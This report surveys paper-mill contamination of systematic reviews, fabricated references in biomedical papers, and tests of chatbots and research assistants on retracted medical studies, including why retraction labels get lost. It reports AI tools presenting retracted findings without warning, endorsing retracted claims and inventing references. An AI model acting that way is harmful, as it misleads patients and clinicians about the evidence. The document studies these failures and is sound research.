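Xu and colleagues' average of about three contaminated reviews per retracted trial covers only the 312 trials in the study that entered any meta-analysis. The other 1,018 entered none, and the average across all 1,330 is about 0.6.

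### How common are affected reviews?

In *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, Tang and Cai (2025) compared the reference lists of 200,000 life-science systematic reviews, published from 2013 to 2024, with 10,409 papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products. They found matches in 512 reviews and read each one to see how it used the paper-mill article. In 299 reviews (0.15% of the full sample), the article was part of the evidence, either in a meta-analysis or as support in the results section. The other matched reviews cited it elsewhere.

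Tang and Cai measured the share of reviews that use a retracted mill paper, while Xu and colleagues' 16% is how often the result changed in analyses known to include a retracted trial. If 16% of Tang and Cai's 299 reviews had a result that gained or lost significance, that would be about 48 reviews, or 0.02% of the total. This is only an illustration, because Xu and colleagues counted individual meta-analyses rather than reviews and looked only at trials, while many mill papers report laboratory work. Tang and Cai did not test whether the mill papers affected any review's conclusions.

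The 0.15% is also a minimum, since Tang and Cai could only match papers that journals had already retracted. If most mill papers are still unretracted, as the estimates for cancer research suggest, the true share could be many times higher. The 0.15% also describes a review picked at random, so for a question about a drug like tavorel, whose few trials include a retracted one, Xu and colleagues' figures are a better guide to the risk.

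Of the 385 citations to mill papers in the 299 reviews, 124 came after the cited paper had been retracted. A US federal rule issued in January 2023 cited one review that used at least five mill papers. The rule added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. The citation does not show that the mill papers influenced the decision.

### The Pharmakon network

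Journals left in place nearly all the suspect papers linked to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network. The network, which gave its location as Dhaka, Bangladesh, appeared in well over a hundred publications between 2019 and 2022 as an author's affiliation, a funder or a name in the acknowledgements. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) calls it an authorship-for-sale scheme with no real network of scientists behind it.

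A complaint on Twitter about plagiarism led investigators to the network in March 2022. McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre (2026), in *Beyond Retractions*, traced 120 of its publications to 312 authors in 40 countries. About a fifth of the organisations they listed were not academic, including hotels and private addresses. The articles appeared in 56 journals from established publishers, including Elsevier and Springer Nature, and were cited 7,042 times. Only three had been retracted by late 2025.

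Some claims in a fake network's papers may still be true. The network advertised for review articles, and a review can summarise the literature accurately even if some of its authors bought their places. In *How a Questionable Research Network Manipulated Scholarly Publishing*, McIntosh, Draux and colleagues use the cautious word "questionable" because they judged that the group of co-authors grew too quickly to have formed naturally.

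In *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (August 2026), McIntosh followed a much larger set of nearly 2,000 publications. Policy documents had cited 57 of them, clinical guidelines 12 and patents 480. The patent citations probably matter least for treatment, because patents cite earlier work for legal as well as scientific reasons.

It is unclear how many of these publications came from the scheme. Retraction Watch says each has at least one co-author who lists the network as an affiliation, but a full-text search for the network's name in January 2026 found only 140 documents. The larger set may include other papers by the same authors. If so, some of the 12 papers cited in clinical guidelines could be honest work with no connection to the network.

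### Why suspected mill papers collect citations

In July 2026, news reports said that fake cancer papers attract twice as many citations as real ones. The Chinese-language report *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026) cites as its source a bioRxiv preprint by Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and colleagues. Barnett's team applied Scancar and colleagues' cancer-paper classifier to 33,159 papers published from 2012 to 2023 in 20 leading molecular oncology journals. The classifier flagged 4,085 papers (12.3%), including at least one in every journal except *Nature Cancer*.

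The flagged papers had up to twice as many citations as the others. The gap was widest in the first few years after publication and then narrowed. Flagged papers also tended to cite one another, and Barnett thinks that mills include these citations in the price of a paper. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), apparently about the same research, adds that the suspect papers had few readers relative to their citation counts.

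Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies provides data services to academic publishers, pointed out that the classifier's false alarms may matter here too. Barnett replied that some flagged papers may be genuine but that the sample is large enough for the overall trend to hold. A large sample reduces random error, but it would not help if the classifier systematically flags honest papers from busy fields where researchers cite each other heavily. Low readership is harder to explain this way, so it strengthens the case for manipulation.

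Retraction records offer some separate support for the idea that bad papers cite each other. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) compared papers from the same journal and year and found that those citing retracted work had about three times the odds of a later retraction, and about four times the odds of a retraction due to paper mills. The absolute risk was still small. Among papers other than review articles, journals later retracted 0.04% of those with no retracted references and 2.3% of those with five or more. Citing retracted work is therefore a good reason to check a paper more closely, but not to delete it.

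These citations could affect what an assistant finds even if no human reads the papers. A search tool that ranks results by citation count would place paper-mill articles higher, especially in the first years after publication, when journals have had little time to investigate.

### References to papers that do not exist

Some articles cite papers that don't exist. Researchers at Columbia University checked the references in 2.5 million articles from PubMed Central's open-access collection for an audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that, of the 97.1 million references that software could verify, 4,046 references in 2,810 articles matched no existing publication. The share of articles with at least one invented reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the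 first seven weeks of 2026.

The total of 4,046 is tiny beside 97 million, and because the software's precision was 91%, a few hundred of those may be real papers. But each confirmed case is clear evidence that someone cited a source without reading it, and that the reviewers and editors did not look it up. The audit cannot count authors who cite a real paper after reading only the abstract, or after copying the reference from another paper's list. That is probably much more common, and it would help explain why so few citations mention a retraction. At least one published article has cited work on a disease that a researcher made up.

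The increase began in 2024, about when one would expect the first articles written with AI tools to appear, and these tools are known to invent references. The Columbia team notes that increased paper-mill activity and changes in what PubMed Central indexes may also have contributed. The rate of invented references was 57% higher in review articles than in other articles, which is a concern because readers use reviews to learn what the evidence shows without reading each study.

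The fake references look convincing. In one 2025 article on urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references that the software could check were invented. Each was specific to the article's narrow topic and named real urologists as the authors. Because there is no original study to retract, a journal can only warn readers by correcting the article that cites it, which can take a long time. In November 2025 a Springer Nature pharmacy journal published an article that cited a non-existent *Nature* paper and credited it to a co-founder of Retraction Watch. The journal had still not updated the article a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

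## Do chatbots and medical research assistants repeat retracted studies?

Chatbots and medical research assistants repeat retracted studies, often without a warning. The rate depends heavily on the product. In 2025, testers put questions based on the same 21 retracted papers to several tools. ChatGPT used a retracted paper without a warning in about two answers, and Consensus, a search engine for research papers, did so in 18. The rate also depends on how testers word the question and what they count as a failure, so results from different experiments are hard to compare. Almost all the products in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025.

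### Three measures

There are three things to check in an answer that might involve a retracted paper, and most experiments check only one or two of them:

- Surfacing: the retracted paper appears in the answer or among its sources.
- Repetition: the answer presents the paper's finding as true, with or without a citation.
- Disclosure: the answer states that the journal retracted the paper.

Suppose one assistant writes that a trial of tavorel, the hypothetical kidney drug, reported a 40% slowing of kidney decline, but that the journal later retracted the trial. The reader learns more from this answer than if the assistant had left the trial out. Another assistant writes that tavorel slows the decline by 40% and cites the 2022 review. This answer repeats the retracted trial's claim without mentioning the trial, so a tester who looks only at the references would pass it.

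Unflagged use is the failure most likely to mislead a reader. It occurs when an answer relies on or recommends a retracted paper without disclosing the retraction. To count it, a tester has to check whether the answer discloses the retraction, as well as whether it mentions the paper or repeats its findings.

### Questions that a retracted paper answers

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, would use retracted studies by asking it questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article excerpted by beSpacific. If those three were among the five, two answers used a retracted paper with no warning. ChatGPT cited sound papers for other questions, but Gu's team noted that this doesn't show it had recognised the retractions,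 since it may simply have found other papers.

The magazine's journalists then tested four other products with questions based on the same 21 papers. Elicit, Consensus and Ai2 ScholarQA are built for searching research papers, while Perplexity is a general search engine that writes its answers with AI.

| Tool | Retracted papers referenced (of 21) | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o (Gu's team) | 5 | 3 |
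| Elicit, June 2025 | 5 | 0 |
| Perplexity, June 2025 | 11 | 0 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA, June 2025 | 17 | 0 |
| Consensus, June 2025 | 18 | 0 |
| Consensus, August 2025 | 5 | Not reported |

Consensus had improved by August. Its co-founder said this was because the company had started using retraction data from several sources, including publishers and Retraction Watch, but other changes to the product may have contributed. A company can cut its rate by more than two-thirds within about two months, so a published figure may already be out of date when someone reads it.

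Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with Gu's, ran a larger experiment of this kind in *AI misuse of retracted literature*. They searched PubMed for titles containing "stem cell" and either "retraction" or "retracted", and chose 93 research papers. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question and put it to ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-v3. For example, they asked which study concludes that certain particles released by bone marrow stem cells may help treat glioblastoma, a brain cancer.

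| Model | Used a retracted paper | Disclosed the retraction | Used it without disclosure | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 28 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 37 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 82 |

All the numbers are out of 93 and come from the paper's table, except the unflagged uses, which are calculated by subtraction. The paper's text differs from the table in two places. It gives 47 disclosures for ChatGPT, which makes little difference, and it once gives 53 as the number of retracted papers Grok used. The 53 must be wrong, because the text also states that 59 of the papers were used by both ChatGPT and Grok. With the table's figure of 69 for Grok, at least one model used 74 + 69 − 59 = 84 papers. This is why *Dead Science Walking* (2026), an article on AI systems that do scientific research, reports that the three models used 84 of the 93 papers,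 although no single model used that many.

Yao and colleagues report that ChatGPT recognised 49.5% of the papers as retracted, a percentage that includes 19 questions on which it didn't use a retracted paper. Among the 74 answers that did use one, ChatGPT disclosed the retraction in 62%, and each time it explained the reason and advised caution. Grok disclosed the retraction in 46% of its answers that used a retracted paper.

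DeepSeek was the least useful model, although it had the fewest unflagged uses of retracted studies and would have ranked first in an experiment that counted only retracted citations. It invented a paper in most of its answers, and towards the end of the session it often added a made-up author, journal and year.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues also asked about 20 non-retracted articles from the same journals and years as the first 20 retracted ones. None of the models called a non-retracted article retracted. ChatGPT identified eight of the first ten and linked to relevant articles for all of the next ten. Grok found 16 of the 20, and DeepSeek invented a reference every time. ChatGPT and Grok were therefore nearly as likely to find a retracted paper as a non-retracted one (80% against about 90% for ChatGPT, and 74% against 80% for Grok). With only 20 non-retracted articles, these small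 gaps may be due to chance.

ChatGPT used retracted papers to answer 24% of Gu's questions and 80% of Yao's, although both teams tested GPT-4o. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. If someone asks which study reached a particular conclusion, the paper that reached it is the correct answer, retracted or not. Yao and colleagues say they expected a good model to find most of the retracted papers. Their 80% is therefore closer to a measure of how well ChatGPT searches, and the failures are the 28 cases in which it didn't disclose the retraction. The two tests also covered different fields, and OpenAI may have changed the product between them.

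The Yao experiment's disclosure rates also depend on how the researchers chose papers and asked questions. They found the papers by searching titles for "retraction" and "retracted", so even a basic title search could reveal these retractions. They also asked many questions in a row, and Grok's answers grew more detailed as each session went on, including about retractions. Someone who asks a single question might see fewer warnings than the researchers did.

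### Nine tools, fifteen papers

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. A team at the Medical University of Graz in Austria tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. Six were general chatbots or search engines (ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 5, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity), and three were made for research (Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS).

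The researchers chose the ten most-cited retracted papers listed by Retraction Watch and the five whose retractions were closest to 23 May 2025. Thirteen of the 15 were medical. They included Wakefield's vaccine paper and a 2020 trial of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. For each paper, the team asked five questions in one chat:

1. Give me an overview of publications on this topic (described by the paper's keywords).
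2. Give me relevant articles on the topic.
3. Summarise this article (identified by title and authors).
4. Is this article retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

They removed any retraction label from the titles they typed in and asked every question twice. Two researchers scored each answer as right or wrong. They marked an answer wrong if it called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction. For the first two questions, a tool lost the point if it included the retracted paper without a warning.

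| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Unflagged in topic overviews (of 15) | Scores that changed on repeating the question (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

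Among these experiments, the topic overviews are the closest to ordinary use because the prompt doesn't mention the retracted paper or its conclusion. Across all nine tools, the retracted paper appeared without a warning in 43 of 135 cases (32%). The rate was 26% for the general tools and 44% for the research tools.

Getting all five answers right is a much harder test. A tool that answered each question correctly 88% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right for only about 53% of the papers, which was ChatGPT 5's actual score. A tool that always failed one question would score zero even if it always got the other four right, so the research tools' zeros do not mean that all their answers were wrong.

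Direct questions about retraction are probably a weak point for these tools. In a separate test, MSK Library librarians asked SciSpace's chat feature whether a paper on the breast cancer drug tamoxifen had been retracted. It replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." A paper's original text cannot mention a later retraction, so a feature that reads only that text would always fail this question. The librarians also found that Elicit's summary of the paper gave no warning, even though the word "RETRACTED" appeared throughout Elicit's plain-text view of it.

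Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools. Copilot had 2 unflagged papers out of 15, which is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 38%. SciSpace had 8, which is consistent with 30% to 75%, so even the ranges for the best and worst results overlap. Labenbacher and colleagues therefore treat their comparisons between tools as exploratory.

Tools also got credit on the overview questions for leaving out a retracted paper, whatever the reason. The researchers could not tell whether a tool had recognised the retraction, lacked the paper in its database, or found better papers. They later ran the two overview questions for a comparison group of sound papers, and the tools found the right one in up to 90% of cases. This suggests that at least some of the tools can usually find a paper from its keywords, but the researchers used newer versions of the tools for this check.

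ChatGPT 4 may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to write the keywords. When they had three other chatbots write keywords for the same papers, 68% to 78% of the terms matched between any two chatbots, so any advantage was probably small.

The choice of papers could bias the results in either direction. Highly cited papers turn up easily in searches, but their retractions also get more publicity. The five recent retractions were at most a few months old when the team ran the tests, so a tool with an older copy of the literature could not have caught them. One of the highly cited papers was a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted and replaced with a corrected version that had similar results. Mentioning this trial without a warning counts as an error under the scoring rules, but it hardly misleads the reader about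 the diet.

Labenbacher and colleagues also write that Gu's team found unflagged references to retracted studies in answers to more than 70% of prompts. This doesn't match the five of 21 answers that *MIT Technology Review* reported, which makes the higher figure doubtful.

### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is made for health professionals, so it matters more for medicine than the nine tools in the main comparison. Labenbacher and colleagues analysed it separately because it covers only health care. It was fully right on 2 of 13 papers (15%). The three research tools were never fully right, and all the general chatbots did better than OpenEvidence.

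OpenEvidence did well on topic overviews, though the researchers give no count for these. Most of its trouble was with identifying retracted articles. A doctor who asks it for an overview of a treatment may therefore be less likely to meet a retracted study than someone using SciSpace, but a doctor who asks it whether a particular paper is still valid could get a wrong answer. The test covered only 13 papers and one version from July 2025, so it is a weak basis for judging a medical product, and there seems to be no larger public test of OpenEvidence.

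### Asking a chatbot to check a reference list

In 2025, Metze and colleagues tested whether 21 chatbots could identify the retracted papers in a list of 132 references, as described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Fifty were the most-cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else in Retraction Watch's ranking. Another fifty were Boldt's most-cited papers still in good standing. The remaining 32 were by other people named J. Boldt.

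On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' sound papers. This difference suggests that the chatbots relied partly on Boldt's reputation. They may have had much more text to draw on about the scandal than about which papers it affected.

The false alarms would be a bigger problem in a normal reference list than in this one, where 38% of the papers were retracted. At the rate for recent health research, about three in a list of 1,000 references would be retracted. A chatbot that finds half of those and wrongly flags 4.5% of the others would produce one or two correct warnings and about 45 false ones.

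Metze's false-alarm rate may overstate how often chatbots would wrongly flag sound papers on other lists. Yao's experiment found no false alarms among 20 sound papers. Thelwall (2026) tested offline models on 34,070 sound papers in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* and found only 55 false alarms. Metze gave the chatbots a list full of one notorious author's work and told them to say which papers were retracted, and both may have encouraged them to guess.

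Three months later, the researchers retested seven of the chatbots with the original prompt and a shorter one. The answers had changed, and some chatbots now described papers as "worth double-checking" or "high-risk". Metze considers such labels useless in practice because the user still has to look up each paper. Serge Horbach, a sociologist of science, took the study as a warning not to use chatbots this way, but Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, pointed out that a conscientious author might well do so to save time.

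### Do models treat the retracted findings as true?

The experiments so far mostly concern papers and references. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) also tested the claims themselves. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model, in September 2024 without web search, so their results describe an offline model, not a medical assistant that can search.

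The researchers began with 217 retracted or questioned papers that had received the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. They gave the model each paper's title and abstract and asked it to rate the research on the four-star scale that the UK government uses to assess universities. They did this 30 times per paper, which produced 6,510 reports. None of the reports mentioned a retraction or any of the errors behind one. Almost three-quarters of the papers had an average rating between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

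The model was not asked whether the papers were retracted, but a human reviewer who knew would surely have mentioned it. The omission is easier to excuse for some papers, because only 153 of the 219 originally in the set were plainly retracted or withdrawn. Another 26 had been retracted and replaced, and the other 40 had corrections, expressions of concern, unofficial criticism or, in one case, a retraction that the journal had reversed.

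The set shrank from 219 to 217 papers because the researchers had accidentally pasted in the retraction notice instead of the abstract for two of them. Those two averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the bottom of the scale. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that the model could rate a retracted paper low when the text it was given mentioned the retraction.

In the second part of the study, the researchers took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times per claim whether it was true. They left out papers retracted only for reasons that would not cast doubt on the finding, such as duplicate publication.

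| Answer | Number (of 610) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True, or probably true | 267 | 44% |
| In line with research | 58 | 10% |
| Partly true | 79 | 13% |
| Debated or uncertain | 67 | 11% |
| Not established or not supported | 132 | 22% |
| False | 7 | 1% |

About two-thirds of the answers were favourable. The model answered "true" all ten times for 12 of the claims. For five others, it answered "true" at least once and "not true" or "not established" at least once, so two people asking the same question could get conflicting answers.

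One of the claims was certainly false. It named an extinct species as the earliest known cheetah, but the species was based on a single forged fossil, and the paper was retracted in 2012. The model's training date does not explain the error, because the paper had already been retracted by then. Only three of the 61 retractions came after that date.

The model did better on some prominent health topics. It never endorsed COVID-19 claims about ivermectin, face masks and vaccination, or a claim linking hearing aids with dementia. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that it had either been trained on a lot of text about the COVID-19 topics or been given safeguards for them. Neither is likely to help with a drug as obscure as tavorel.

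The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret because the researchers did not ask about similar claims from sound papers. A model that tends to agree with any plausible statement would also give mostly favourable answers. A retracted finding can still be true, because a retraction removes the evidence for a claim without proving the opposite. The study shows that the model repeats claims from retracted papers, but not how many of those claims are wrong.

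### From test results to ordinary questions

None of these experiments measures how often an ordinary medical question leads to unflagged use. That rate depends on three things:

chance of unflagged use = chance that a retracted paper is relevant to the question × chance that it surfaces × chance that the answer gives no warning

In experiments that start from a retracted paper, such as Yao's test, every question has a retracted paper behind it. ChatGPT used the retracted paper 80% of the time in that test and left out the warning in 38% of those answers, so about 30% of all its answers used a retracted paper without flagging it (0.80 × 0.38 ≈ 0.30). That share would be lower if only some of the questions had a retracted paper behind them.

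The everyday figure could be quite different, as a rough calculation shows. Retracted papers with intact abstracts make up about 0.03% of PubMed's records. In recent health research, the share of retracted papers is higher, at up to about 0.3%. If an assistant drew ten papers at random, the chance that at least one was retracted would be between 0.3% and 3%. If it used that paper every time and omitted the warning in 38% of cases, between 0.1% and 1.1% of answers would use a retracted paper without a warning.

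Real searches are not random draws, so the true rate could be well outside this range. It should be lower for broad questions than for narrow ones. When someone asks a chatbot about tavorel, or about a retracted study they have just seen in the news, the first chance is close to 100% again, so the experimental rates are a reasonable guide.

These tests also understate the problem. Most count retracted papers, so they miss second-hand claims and fabricated papers that no journal has retracted. To measure these, testers would have to check the content of each answer against the retracted findings, which takes far more work than checking the references.

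*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score that separates harmful citations from legitimate ones:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

If an answer has no supporting citations, the denominator is set to 1 to avoid dividing by zero. An answer that discusses Wakefield's paper as history loses no points. An answer with ten supporting citations, one of them to an unflagged retracted paper, scores 0.9. If the tavorel trial is the only citation, the answer scores 0.

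The score can be high even when a medical answer is poorly supported. Adding nine citations about kidney disease in general would raise the tavorel answer's score to 0.9, but the retracted trial would still be the only evidence about the drug. An answer supported entirely by invented references would get a perfect 1, so DeepSeek would have scored very high in Yao's experiment. According to the article, high scores mean little unless the questions come from areas where retracted papers are concentrated. Testers would need to report invented references alongside the score and mark which citation the main conclusion depends on.

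### The evidence on 2026 models

The published tests are more than a year behind the products people now use. Labenbacher and colleagues published their study in May 2026, but its data come from the summer of 2025, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5. Yao's team tested GPT-4o and Grok 3, and Thelwall's team used a model from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often assistants released in 2026 repeat retracted medical studies.

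Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that a scientific dataset used to train language models contains about 12,200 retracted papers. But he tested models on corrected errors in European Union law, so his study does not show how they handle retracted medical studies.

The most recent evidence is two individual answers. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT in or shortly before October 2026 whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT described a peer-reviewed study by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell food researcher, as "the most directly relevant", but did not mention that its journal had retracted it in April 2017.

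They then asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a protein found on immune cells, regulates the immune response. This is closer to a question a medical researcher might ask. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation" to use, but the journal had retracted that paper for falsified data in July 2024, about two years earlier.

These examples show that AI tools still use retracted studies without flagging the retraction, even when the user asks for reliable research. They don't show how often this happens, because McIntosh and Agrawal do not say how many questions they tried before finding them, or which version of ChatGPT they used. The rate could have fallen a lot since 2025, as it did for Consensus after two months of work on its retraction data. Repeating the Graz team's 75 questions with current versions of the same tools would be a fairly easy way to find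 out.

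## Why does a retraction notice fail to reach the answer?

Before an assistant can mention a retraction, the journal has to decide to retract the paper and post a notice on its website, databases have to record the decision, the assistant's builder has to copy that record, and the search has to pass it to the language model along with the paper's text. The model then has to include it in the answer. Warnings get lost at every step, and a paper that only repeats the retracted finding has no warning attached to it.

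### The wait for a decision

Journals often take years to act. Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post-Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, describe complaints they sent to editors and publishers about 891 papers whose data they thought untrustworthy. They sent the first in November 2017. By the end of April 2024 the journals had decided 263 cases (30%), with 152 retractions and 75 expressions of concern. The estimated median wait was 38 months, and journals settled only 13% of cases within a year. A UK parliamentary committee had recommended a response within two months.

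The 30% is low partly because many complaints were recent. Journals had decided 66 (80%) of the 83 sent by the end of 2020, so most complaints seem to get a decision eventually. The sample is unusual, since three-quarters of the papers came from Egypt and one team chose them all. But the delays can affect patients. One trial of the fetal pillow, a device used in caesarean sections, dominated the meta-analysis behind a guideline. The journal retracted the trial five years after the first concerns, and the guideline changed only after the retraction.

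Vettori and Iudici found that 18% of the retracted rheumatology papers they studied were retracted more than five years after publication. For retracted papers on brain and spinal tumours, the median time from publication to retraction was about 2.2 years, according to *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*. These figures exclude bad papers that journals never retract.

### The notice and the label

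When a journal retracts a paper, its publisher has to make the retraction recognizable to both readers and software. NISO's 2024 guide recommends putting "RETRACTED:" in front of the title, stamping the PDF, adding the retraction date to the first page, and linking the paper and the notice to each other. The colon is meant to keep programs from confusing a dental paper about retracted teeth with a retracted paper. The guide also recommends notifying the databases and archives that received the original.

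The guide also lists 23 pieces of information for a retracted paper's metadata, the structured record that programs read. Eight are essential, and another 14 are essential if the publisher has them. Publishers don't have to follow the guide. NISO wrote it because publishers handled retractions differently. Some deleted the paper's record instead of updating it. Others gave the retraction notice and the paper the same DOI, the permanent identifier that programs use to look up an article, which makes it hard for a program to tell the two apart.

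Several audits have found missing labels on publishers' own websites and files:

- *A systematic review of ENT retractions* examined 225 retracted papers on ear, nose and throat medicine. Journals had issued a formal notice for 191 of them, but only 100 papers had both a linked notice and a "retracted" watermark.
- In emergency medicine, only 39% of retracted papers had a watermark, according to a study cited in *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis*.
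- More than 20% of the retracted full texts on publishers' websites had no label in *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*.
- Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article*, found a label on 132 of 150 PDFs (88%).

The last result may be better because Suelzer's team sampled the 50 journals with the most retractions, whose publishers presumably had more practice. Even in those journals, the publisher had added the retraction to the title in only 44 of 150 cases. The title matters most for an assistant because nearly every database copies it, whereas a coloured banner on a web page usually isn't copied. Most of these papers predate the NISO guide, so labels on newer retractions may be better.

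The wording of the notice can also be a problem. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* describes vague, euphemistic notices. An assistant that retrieves one might correctly report the retraction but be unable to say whether the result was wrong.

### Databases that disagree

Three sources supply most of the retraction data that a builder of a medical assistant would want. PubMed labels retracted papers in its index. Crossref relies on publishers to register each notice with the DOI of the paper it retracts. According to *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions*, Retraction Watch's staff search publishers' websites and social media every day for keywords such as "withdrawn". They can therefore find retractions that a publisher failed to register. Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and provides it for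 free, with updates every working day.

Suelzer and colleagues looked up their 150 retracted papers in six databases:

| Database | Papers covered | Papers with a retraction label |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 150 | 150 (100%) |
| Ovid MEDLINE | 150 | 150 (100%) |
| Web of Science | 138 | 82 (59%) |
| Scopus | 146 | 73 (50%) |
| PsycINFO | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| CINAHL | 23 | 0 |

PubMed was bound to get 100% because the team found the papers by searching for PubMed's retraction label, which excluded any retracted paper that PubMed had not labelled. The ear, nose and throat review tested PubMed more fairly and found that 4% of its records lacked the publisher's notice. The Scopus and Web of Science figures are more informative, but they are several years old and both databases may have improved.

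A much larger comparison, *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (Schneider, Lee and colleagues, 2023), listed 49,924 publications that at least one of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science marked as retracted. All four marked only 1,593 of them (3%). Many of these papers are missing from at least one of the four databases, and a database can't label a paper that it doesn't contain. Sebo and Sebo cite the 3% as the share that the four sources index consistently, which makes it sound as if the sources contradict each other about all the rest.

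*Reassessment of the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2024) found that, in April 2023, just over one in five of the papers it examined were marked as retracted in one source but listed as ordinary papers in another. For roughly three-quarters of the papers, the sources that covered the paper agreed, though not all four covered it. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* extended the comparison to 11 databases and 85,392 items, counted only papers that a database covers, and still found low agreement.

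Retraction labels can also disappear. Schneider's group published a dataset of papers that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but no longer did in July 2024. Some of these labels may have been removed because they were wrong. Either way, a builder who checks only one source, and only once, will get some papers wrong.

### Old copies, snapshots and licensed archives

A publisher can mark a paper as retracted on its own website, but not on every copy elsewhere. NISO acknowledges that publishers may not know where copies are, especially when authors have posted them. University repositories often hold the author's accepted manuscript, which was finished before the retraction, so the file has no retraction notice unless someone adds one. The ophthalmology study tested Unpaywall and Open Access Button, two services that find free copies of papers. About 20% of the retracted full texts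 they found were not identifiable as retracted, so an assistant that collects papers this way would get those without a warning.

Research on medical assistants often relies on a dated snapshot of the literature. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024) introduced the MedRAG toolkit in February 2024, with a collection that includes 23.9 million PubMed articles. That collection can't contain any later retraction. In November 2025, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) used the same toolkit and searched the same number of PubMed articles, with a set-up informed by a survey of 35 earlier studies. *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark from January 2026, also uses a PubMed subset of that size. The identical number suggests that both reused the 2024 copy, which would leave *MRAG* almost two years behind on retractions. Companies that sell medical assistants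 may update far more often, but few publish the date of their copy.

A downloaded list of retractions also goes out of date. The Retraction Watch database had about 36,000 retractions when *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* described it in 2023, and the total has nearly doubled since. A copy downloaded in 2023 and never updated would now be missing almost half of the retractions.

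Publishers also license whole archives to AI companies. In 2024 Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a $10 million deal that gave Microsoft access to nearly 3,000 journals for training AI models. The companies have not publicly described any step for removing or labelling retracted papers, though they may have taken one. A publisher's archive might have better labels than a copy from elsewhere if the publisher had updated its files, but a paper retracted after the transfer would arrive without a label.

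### What models remember about retractions

A model that had learned about retractions during training could add a warning even when the label was missing. Thelwall tested this in 2026 with three offline models: OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. He used 161 retracted papers from his team's earlier set of studies that had attracted a lot of public attention. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Because of the publicity and the early dates, these retractions should be among those the models were most likely to have learned.

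Thelwall gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted.

| Model | Retractions recognised (of 161) |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

Using several models would not help much, because they tended to recognise the same papers. All three recognised 14 papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Between them, the models recognised 36 papers and missed the other 125 (78%).

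When a model did recognise a retraction, the details it gave were usually wrong. For a famous paper on superconductivity, Gemma gave "data fabrication" as the reason, but according to the journal's notice, the paper did not accurately describe the materials, measurements and data processing. The models also gave wrong journal names, and almost always gave the wrong volume number.

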